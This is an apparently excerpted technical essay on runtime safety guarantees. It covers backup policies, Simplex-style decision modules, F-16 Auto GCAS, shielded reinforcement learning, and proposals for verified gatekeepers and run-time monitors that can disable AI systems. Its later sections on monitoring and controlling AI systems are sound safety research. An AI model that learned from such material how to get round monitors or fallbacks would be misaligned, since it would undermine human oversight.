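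For the car with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s², this bound is 0.375 m/s². The required gap at 20 m/s rises from 42.81 to 46.29 meters when the advanced controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². A million-fold reduction in risk requires little extra distance, but only if the normal distribution is still accurate for pushes larger than any observed. Extreme gusts may be far more common than it predicts. Testing cannot settle this directly, because it would take about three billion hours without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour.

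Physical limits can provide better evidence. A map can show that no slope on a route is steeper than 2 percent, and a motor's design limits the force it can produce if it fails. The robust check can use these limits as true bounds. The designer then needs a probability only for the remaining disturbances, such as gusts of wind.

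## What the argument requires of the model, the sensors and the computer

The safety theorem applies only if the car behaves as its model describes, which includes disturbances staying within the model's limit. It also assumes that the module has the correct state of the car, commands arrive on time and no new obstacles appear. If one of these assumptions is doubtful, the designer can often replace it with a weaker one, but the car then has to keep a larger gap.

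### A road with less grip than the model assumes

Let F(x, u) be the state that the real system reaches one period after applying action u in state x. The theorem requires the model to allow for it:

F(x, u) = f(x, u, w) for some w in W

This must hold in every state the system visits, for whatever action it applies there, including the backup policy's actions.

When the module allows for an unknown push of up to 0.2 m/s², it lets a car moving at 20 m/s accelerate at 2 m/s² if the gap is at least 44.60 meters. Suppose the gap is exactly 44.60 meters, nothing pushes the car, and the road is wet, as in the earlier example, so the brakes deliver only 3 m/s². After one period, the car is 42.59 meters from the wall and moving at 20.2 m/s, as the model predicts. The module rejects the next proposal and brakes, but the car again hits the wall at about 12 m/s. The module commanded −5 m/s² and the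 car's acceleration was −3 m/s², so w was 2 m/s², ten times the assumed limit.

The error did not show earlier because the car had not yet braked hard. A tenth of a second after braking begins, the car is moving at 19.9 m/s, while the model's upper limit is 19.72 m/s. A module that compares its predictions with measurements can detect the error then, but the car now needs 66 meters to stop and has less than 41. Testing the brakes gently beforehand would not have revealed the error, because the wet road can still provide any deceleration below 3 m/s².

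The designer can instead account for wet roads in the model. If the brakes may deliver only 3 m/s² and the push may reduce that by 0.2 m/s², the module should require a gap of 75.0 meters. That is 30.4 meters more than it needs on a dry road.

A more modest precaution is to check against a region smaller than the one proved safe. Hobbs and colleagues call the strip between the two regions a buffer, and recommend a backup policy that returns the system to the smaller region if something pushes it out. A 5-meter buffer would protect the car as long as it braked at 4.3 m/s² or more, instead of the 4.8 m/s² that the original calculation assumes, but it would not be enough on the wet road.

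### Errors in the measured state

Sensors are never exact, so the module usually knows only that the state lies in some set X, which contains every state consistent with the readings. The one-step check then becomes

accept u if f(x, u, w) is in R for every x in X and every w in W

Suppose the distance reading can be off by up to 0.5 meters and the speed reading by up to 0.2 m/s. If the measured speed is 20 m/s and the advanced controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the module should accept the proposal only if the measured distance is at least 45.97 meters, which is 1.37 meters more than with exact readings. The speed error accounts for 0.87 meters of the difference, and the same error adds more at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

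The module can make X smaller by using earlier readings. A state belongs in X only if it fits the latest reading and could have followed from a state in the previous X.

Measurement errors can affect the backup policy too. Full braking is the same action regardless of the sensor readings, but the spacecraft policy u = −x₁ − x₂ depends on them. If position and velocity can each be wrong by 0.1, the commanded acceleration can be wrong by 0.2. The ellipse V ≤ 1 is invariant even with an unknown acceleration of that size, so the policy still works. However, the sensor errors then account for all the disturbance the proof allows, so it no longer covers another disturbance of the same size.

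A sensor can also freeze. If the distance reading stays at 60 meters while the car moves at 20 m/s, it is wrong by 20 meters after one second, and the module keeps accepting proposals. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that check for stale or missing signals and unreasonable values. If every reading has a time stamp, the module can also allow for its age by subtracting about 2 meters from the measured gap for every 0.1 s at this speed.

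### Motion between checks

A module that tests a backup path only at sampled times can miss a violation between them, just as the drone was safe at two checks but passed through a thin fence in between. The remedy given earlier was a margin of LΔ/2, where Δ is the time between samples and L is the fastest rate at which the distance to a violation can change. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints*, calculate L by multiplying the fastest rate at which the state can change under the backup policy by the most that the distance to a violation can change per unit of change in the state.

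For a drone with a top speed of 20 m/s and samples 0.1 s apart, the margin is about 1 meter. Because the margin has to cover the fastest state in the region, the drone must stay this far from the fence even when it flies past slowly. Halving the time between samples halves the margin but doubles the number of states to test.

The car heading for the wall needs no such margin because its gap only shrinks, so it is smallest at the end of each period. Other systems may need a margin in only one direction. Damare and colleagues separately calculate how far each variable could rise and fall in one period. A voltage that can rise quickly but falls slowly then needs a large margin only at its upper limit.

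### Late commands and crashed computers

If a check takes too long, the module can apply the backup policy or the next command in a stored plan, as "The induction argument and its premises" explains. This requires no extra margin as long as the module can still send a command on time.

If the computer crashes, it sends no commands, so the brakes need their own timer that applies them when commands stop arriving. Suppose the hardware repeats the last command for one period before it brakes. A car that was accelerating at 2 m/s² keeps accelerating for another 0.1 s, so the module should have required a gap of 47.56 meters, 3 meters more than before. To avoid an emergency stop after every brief interruption, the designer might let the hardware wait three periods, which raises the extra distance to 9 meters.

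The backup policy and the decision module must also keep running after the crash, and they may not if they share an operating system with the advanced controller. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes a later version of the architecture, *System-Level Simplex*, that runs both on a separate chip, so a crash on the main processor does not stop them. This requires extra hardware but no extra distance.

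### Obstacles that appear after the check

The theorem assumes that the constraint set does not change. If a truck drops a crate 30 meters in front of a car moving at 20 m/s, the car's state is now outside the viability kernel, although its controller made no error. Even with full braking on a dry road, the car hits the crate at 10 m/s.

A stored plan stays safe when the module's computation fails, but it may lead into an obstacle that appears later. The module therefore has to test the stored plan again whenever the constraints change. Hobbs and colleagues point out that changes are easier to handle with simulated backup paths than with a region computed in advance, because the module only has to update the simulation. Even then, the module may find that the old plan is unsafe and that there is no safe plan to replace it.

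To keep the guarantee, the module must allow for obstacles before they appear. If a person may walk toward the car at up to 1.5 m/s, they can cover 6.5 meters during the next period and the stop that follows, so the required gap grows from 44.60 to 51.1 meters. For an oncoming vehicle at 20 m/s, it grows to 131 meters. Either could still run into the car after it has stopped, so the module can guarantee only that the car will be stationary before any contact.

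Someone may also step out from beyond where the car can see. If the car can see only 30 meters ahead, it should drive no faster than about 15 m/s.

Calculated separately, the additions for the wet road, the sensor errors, one missed command and the walking person total 41 meters. Allowing for all four at once increases the required gap by 47 meters, from 44.60 to 92. The combined increase is larger because weaker braking makes each extra bit of speed add more stopping distance and gives the person more time to approach.

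### RSimplex and physical damage

A model that is accurate when a mission starts can become wrong when something breaks. The original Simplex architecture tolerates faulty software, but its safe region was calculated for an undamaged system. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, consider a pendulum balanced on a cart whose damaged wheels have more friction. The added friction changes the system's dynamics, so the original backup policy may no longer keep the system inside the original safe region.

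RSimplex uses the model

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + g(x, t)

where A and B are known matrices and g is everything the model leaves out. In an undamaged system g is small, and each fault replaces it with a different and usually larger function. The designer doesn't have to know these functions but does need limits on their size and on how quickly they change with x.

An *uncertainty monitor* estimates g during operation by comparing the system's actual motion with Ax + Bu. It smooths the difference with a filter, so the estimate lags slightly behind g. The monitor uses the commands the advanced controller actually sends, so its estimate stays accurate even if those commands are nonsense. The decision module switches to the backup policy when the estimate is larger than an undamaged system could produce, or when the state is about to leave a safe set S.

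The backup policy must also work for the damaged system. One version adds a correction to its normal feedback that cancels the estimated effect of the fault. The estimate lags, so some of the effect remains, but Wang and colleagues prove that the real state stays within a distance ε of the path that an ideal system with g = 0 would follow from the same starting point.

S is constructed from this result by taking an ellipsoid that lies inside the constraint set and is invariant for the ideal system, then shrinking it by ε. If the state is in S when the backup policy takes over, the ideal path stays in S, so the real path stays in the original ellipsoid. The theorem gives no guarantee if the damage has already pushed the state out of S by the time of the switch.

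Shrinking the ellipsoid makes the module more conservative. For the spacecraft's ellipse V ≤ 1, an ε of 0.1 would remove about a fifth of the area. A faster filter reduces ε but can make the system less stable. Stronger feedback also reduces ε, but it can make the ellipsoid so thin that little of it remains after shrinking. Wang and colleagues therefore describe a version with several backup policies, whose safe sets together cover a larger region.

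In 99.9 percent of 5,000 simulated aircraft runs, the monitor detected an injected fault within 0.2 seconds. The runs varied the time of the fault and the aircraft's starting state, but all used the same kind of fault. The safety proof covers every fault within the stated limits, and it holds even if detection is slower, because the module also switches at the boundary of S.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the sensors and actuators keep working and that faults do not follow each other too quickly. RSimplex would not protect the car on the wet road, because the monitor would detect nothing until the car braked, and a stronger braking command cannot increase the available grip.

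### The F-16's ground collision system

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has to deal with most of these problems in service. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts a collision from navigation data, a description of the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

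In the May 2016 rescue over Arizona, the student pilot's instructor was watching from another aircraft and radioed him three times to recover. The system took over at about the third call. Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery* that the instructor did not know at first whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft, and found out only from the cockpit recording. Lockheed Martin reports that the student regained consciousness during the maneuver and pulled up harder.

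The buffer has to cover errors in the map, the navigation data and the predicted maneuver, but pilots will not accept an arbitrarily large one. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew toward the ground at different angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the maneuver would still clear the ground.

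At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 300 meters in 1.5 seconds, and all the safety margins have to fit within that distance. At 20 m/s, the car would travel only 30 meters in 1.5 seconds, much less than the 47 meters it needed to allow for all four problems at once.

The developers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

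The same priorities determine what the system does when its own equipment fails. If the navigation unit reported the wrong orientation, the maneuver could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Separate hardware and software tests therefore monitor the components the system depends on, and Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if one of them fails. The car's brake timer instead stops the car when the computer fails, because braking is normally safe even without good information. Auto GCAS can't rely on that because an automatic maneuver near the ground is unsafe without good information, and the F-16 still has a pilot to fly it.

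### Proofs, flight tests and rescues

The safety theorem does not cover Auto GCAS as pilots use it. Pilots can turn the system off or interrupt a recovery, so the advanced controller can bypass the decision module. The system also does not activate during landing or aerial refueling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. These exceptions are sensible, but the induction argument does not apply in any of these cases.

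Even without such exceptions, a proof covers only a model of the aircraft. Tests are needed to show how well the real aircraft, its sensors and its map match that model. Shapiro reports that a test program completed in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, we could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 550 fails. Tests cannot include every situation. Air Force Reserve Command mentions a test team that checks fixes for Auto GCAS problems found in the field.

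According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli division gave the same figures as a minimum when announcing that Israel's F-16s would receive the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). That report appeared on December 2, 2026, but the count may be several years old, because Lockheed Martin's page gives the same totals and still describes installations in 2019 and 2020 as future plans.

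The rescues are strong evidence that the system prevents crashes. To know how often it fails, we would also need to know how many aircraft hit the ground while it was on, and how many did so after the pilot had turned it off or a fault had disabled it. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the system can prevent 98 percent of such F-16 crashes. That is far short of commercial aviation's one-in-a-billion standard, but a large improvement for a fighter pilot.

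The US Navy will also begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. These aircraft roll and climb differently from an F-16, so engineers need a new model of the recovery maneuver and new flight tests to check it.

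## Safety guarantees with learned models and for AI systems

The safety theorem still holds when the advanced controller is a neural network, because it holds for any proposed action. If the dynamics model is learned, however, the one-step check predicts the next state from an estimate, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

Suppose the car's designer doesn't know how strong the brakes are, so the car measures its deceleration in full-braking tests. The measurements average 5 m/s², and each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². To keep the probability of overestimating the brakes to at most one in 10,000, the module has to subtract 3.72 standard errors from the average. Without disturbances, it can then let the car hold 20 m/s at a gap of 53.5 meters after one test, 45.2 meters after nine and 42.9 meters after a hundred. With exact knowledge of the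 brakes, 42 meters would be enough.

Even a hundred tests on dry roads provide no evidence about wet ones. If the brakes are weaker than the module assumes, that error is also present at every check. The chance that the model is wrong therefore counts once for the whole run, while the chance of an unlucky disturbance adds up with each check.

### Shielding with a Gaussian-process model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn a model of the dynamics while a neural network learns to control the system by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The designer must supply a linear backup policy and a backup set that is invariant under that policy, despite disturbances and sensor noise. The system must start in that set, and its dynamics must be Lipschitz continuous. The designer must also know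 the limits of the disturbances and the size of the sensor noise.

Meeting these requirements takes some knowledge of the dynamics. In the experiments, the backup policies came from linear approximations of the simulated systems. For a real system without known equations, the designer would need another way to find a backup policy and prove that its set is invariant.

A *Gaussian process* fits a smooth function to data and gives an error bar for each prediction. The error bar is narrow near past observations and widens away from them. The module uses one Gaussian process per state variable to predict N steps, the first under the proposed action and the rest under the backup policy. At each step k, it approximates the possible states by a normal distribution with mean μₖ and covariance matrix Σₖ, and encloses most of them in the ellipsoid

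(x − μₖ)ᵀΣₖ⁻¹(x − μₖ) ≤ z²

The module accepts the action if every ellipsoid satisfies the constraints and the last one lies inside the backup set. For a limit on a single variable, such as a pole's angle, the predicted mean must stay at least z standard deviations from the limit. Where data are scarce, the ellipsoids are larger and the module rejects more actions.

If εₜ is the permitted chance of failure at check t, the theorem states that the system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least

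1 − (ε₀ + ε₁ + ... + ε_T)

This holds if the model's error bars are reliable, which the theorem assumes with probability at least 1 − δ. If εₜ is one in 10,000, the bound is about 98 percent over 200 steps and 90 percent over 1,000.

As in statistical shielding, a shrinking εₜ extends the bound to unlimited time, but here doing so does not require ever more simulations. To keep the total risk at 5 percent, z only has to rise to about 6.8 after an hour at ten checks a second, and the computation takes no longer.

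### Weak points in the probability bound

Using a z this large assumes that the normal distribution is accurate far from its mean. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the distributions for normality with 5,000 samples per prediction step. In one obstacle-avoidance task, 13 of 21 steps failed at least one test. The deviations may be small, and some may come from the approximate sampling method. But 5,000 samples are too few to show how often the one-in-10,000 cases occur.

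The calculation also treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent. A model that overestimates the braking force at one step will probably do so at the next, so the errors add up over the whole stop instead of canceling out.

The ellipsoids are also smaller than the proof requires. The default z of 3.82 is enough for a single limit on one variable, but in four variables an ellipsoid of that size contains only 99.4 percent of a normal distribution, while the proof assumes 99.99 percent. The proof also accounts for the risk of only one prediction, although a recovery succeeds only if the predictions hold at every step. For four variables and a 20-step path, raising z to about 5.5 would fix both problems, but the module would reject more actions.

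### Results in simulation

By the end of training, the method kept all ten simulated tasks safe in each of five training runs. In one obstacle task, it scored 22.9 points on average, while a standard method that only penalizes violations scored 34.2 but was never safe. The shield reduced the score more in a task that rewarded moving a cart while balancing a pole on it. There, the shielded controller scored 30.7 points, while the penalty method scored 171 and was safe about 81 percent of the time.

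Violations occurred early in training, before the model had enough data. Training also begins by collecting data from random actions, which the module cannot check because it does not yet have a model. The theorem covers neither period because it assumes reliable error bars. On a real robot, the designer could collect the first data by running the backup policy inside the backup set, but those data would reveal little about states outside it.

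The hardest task was controlling a one-legged hopping robot with 11 measured variables. The module rejected every action the neural network proposed, so the robot stood still for 1,000 steps and earned one point for each. The backup set was tiny compared with the range of states the robot needs to hop. No one had proved the set invariant, either. Goodall and Belardinelli tested each candidate with 256 simulated runs, and even if none of them failed, the failure rate could be about 1 percent.

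The method is also slow. In a timing test on the cart and pole, choosing an action took 1.65 seconds with a 20-step prediction and 35.6 seconds with 5,000 random simulations instead.

### Recovery that serves the task

A backup policy designed only for safety often undoes the progress the advanced controller has made. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* measures this loss as *recovery regret*. In each state where the module intervenes, the regret is the best achievable future reward minus the best still achievable after the backup action. The method reduces this regret by letting a planner choose the recovery action.

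The paper proves that the regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the planner looks ahead and γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. The proof assumes a planner that finds the best plan given unlimited search time. With a typical γ of 0.99 and the five steps used in the experiments, γⁿ is about 0.95, so the theorem alone doesn't explain the method's good results.

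Much of the improvement probably comes from training. The neural network learns from the planner's actions and receives a penalty whenever the module rejects one of the network's own. In one task, a robot had to pass through openings in two thick, rotating walls. Ordinary shielding intervened 240 times per attempt, and the robot usually failed to get through the first wall. With the planner, interventions fell to 24 per attempt and the robot learned to reach its goal.

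The planner requires an exact model without random disturbances. It also cannot compensate for a very small recoverable region, because its plans must pass only through recoverable states. Planning took 0.4 seconds per step when the module intervened. On the hopping robot, this method earned 1,000 points, the same as the other shields.

### Reversibility when the constraints are unknown

All these methods need a constraint set, but a designer may not be able to write one down. A robot crossing rough ground at high speed can tip over or break a motor in many ways, and a simulator may reproduce these failures even if nobody has a formula for them.

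In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, Pflueger and Everett (2025) test whether the robot can undo an action. They assume that unsafe states are permanent; a wrecked car, for example, stays wrecked. Suppose the robot is in a safe state x and a proposed action leads to x'. If some sequence of actions leads from x' back to x, then x' must be safe, because otherwise every later state, including x, would be unsafe.

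Reversibility also provides a backup set. Without disturbances, the robot could repeat the path from x to x' and back forever, so the states on that path form a control-invariant set.

The test can be very conservative. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s, 43 meters from the wall, and the advanced controller proposes to hold that speed. To return to the same position and speed, the car would have to stop one meter from the wall, reverse 142 meters and accelerate forward at 2 m/s². A car without a reverse gear would fail the test whenever it moved forward. If the state includes the fuel level, no action that burns fuel is reversible.

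In practice, the program searches for a path back by random sampling and accepts one that ends within a tolerance of x. In 300,000 simulated runs among obstacles, it never accepted an unsafe state. With a tolerance of 0.075, it wrongly rejected a safe action 264,064 times. Doubling the tolerance reduced this to 27,974. But a path that ends near x proves only that this nearby state is safe if x' is, so a looser tolerance can cause the program to accept unsafe actions.

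Pflueger and Everett also used the reversibility test while training a neural network to balance a pole. No training attempts ended in a violation with the test, compared with 77 percent without protection, and the reward was almost the same as with a shield given the true constraints. However, the simulator predicted the training environment exactly, and the program could reset the environment when it found no reversible action, which a robot in the field cannot do.

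The assumption that failures are permanent also excludes many real constraints. For example, a car can run a red light and then drive back to where it was, and the test would accept this unless the model's state included a record of the violation.

### Verified fallbacks for AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving safety for AI systems in general, including ones far more capable than a car's controller. The approach uses a *world model* to describe how the AI's outputs affect the world and a *safety specification* to define which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not. In the terms of the safety theorem, the world model supplies f and W, and the specification supplies the constraint set.

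The proposal includes a run-time monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong and can disable the AI if it finds any. Disabling a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous, so Dalrymple and colleagues add that such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. In their autonomous vehicle example, the backup has to meet fewer requirements and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

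The weaker assumptions matter because a monitor can react too late, as it would have on the wet road. A backup plan that assumed weaker brakes would have saved the car, but only if the decision module had used the same assumption in its one-step check and kept a larger gap from the start.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. A shorter period is easier to verify. As with the plans for the miniature racing cars, each period must end in a state from which the system can still reach the safe mode. Otherwise, a series of approvals does not guarantee lasting safety.

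The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research on this approach. The programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper" (unrelated to the acceptance rule of that name) that would let an AI system operate only with a verified proof of its safety. AI systems would help write the world model and search for proofs, people would audit the model, and a simple, verified program would check the proofs. One example of a specification requires a less than one in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Most of the verification would happen before deployment, although a footnote mentions a decision module that switches between two neural networks.

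The programme's second plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, is much closer to Simplex. For some physical systems, it proposes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three together.

The new plan concentrates on making society more resilient because, Ammann writes, timely international agreement on the gatekeeper approach has become less likely. Because AI has advanced faster than expected, the programme also expanded its work on verification tools, using £18 million originally meant for training AI systems. It will apply these tools first to cybersecurity, where the safety theorem's premises are often easier to meet because engineers can describe software exactly. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one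 of them a crewed helicopter. A verified operating-system core could help keep a backup policy running when other software fails.

### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues address the objection that nobody can model the world accurately enough for such proofs. They argue that the model can include uncertainty about the world. For example, it can represent people by a set of possible behaviors, all of which the verifier has to check. This set plays the same role as W in the safety theorem. As with W, a larger set leaves fewer actions that the verifier can approve, and for some tasks there may be none.

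Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a planner needs to find only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every way an approved action could cause harm. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form people cannot audit. On the other hand, a model can be much simpler than a good policy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

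Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can then test the assumptions or replace them with more cautious ones. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a proof can make people more confident in it than the evidence justifies.

If the AI has a backup set to recover to, one-step switching makes the modeling problem smaller, because the module has to predict only one action and the recovery that might follow.

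### Finding a backup set for an AI system

Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples differ greatly in how well they fit the safety theorem:

| | State | Constraint set | Backup set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-driving car** | Positions and speeds of the car and everything nearby | No collision | Parked away from traffic |
| **DNA synthesizer** | The current order and everything already delivered | No dangerous material delivered | Machine idle |
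| **Medical adviser** | The patient's condition, much of it unmeasured | No avoidable harm | None that suits every patient |

The DNA synthesizer has the simplest backup policy, which is to refuse the order. Refusing needs no recovery path, and the machine can stay idle forever. Defining the constraint set is harder, because someone has to determine which sequences are dangerous. The state must include earlier deliveries, or a customer could order a dangerous sequence in harmless-looking pieces.

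The medical adviser can cause harm by refusing to answer if the patient needs urgent treatment. Handing the case to a doctor may be the best available fallback, but nobody can prove that it will keep the patient safe.

An AI agent that works on a computer can undo some of its actions but not others. If it edits a copy of a database, restoring the original is a reliable backup policy. It cannot unsend an email, so the module has to check the email's possible consequences before the agent sends it. Those consequences depend on what the recipients do, which is much harder to model than the database.

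A proof checker can confirm that the backup policy keeps the modeled system inside the constraint set, but not that the model describes the real system or that the constraint set covers every important harm. Ammann expects people to focus on auditing these specifications and assumptions while AI agents produce the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues add that society should ideally decide together how much risk is acceptable.
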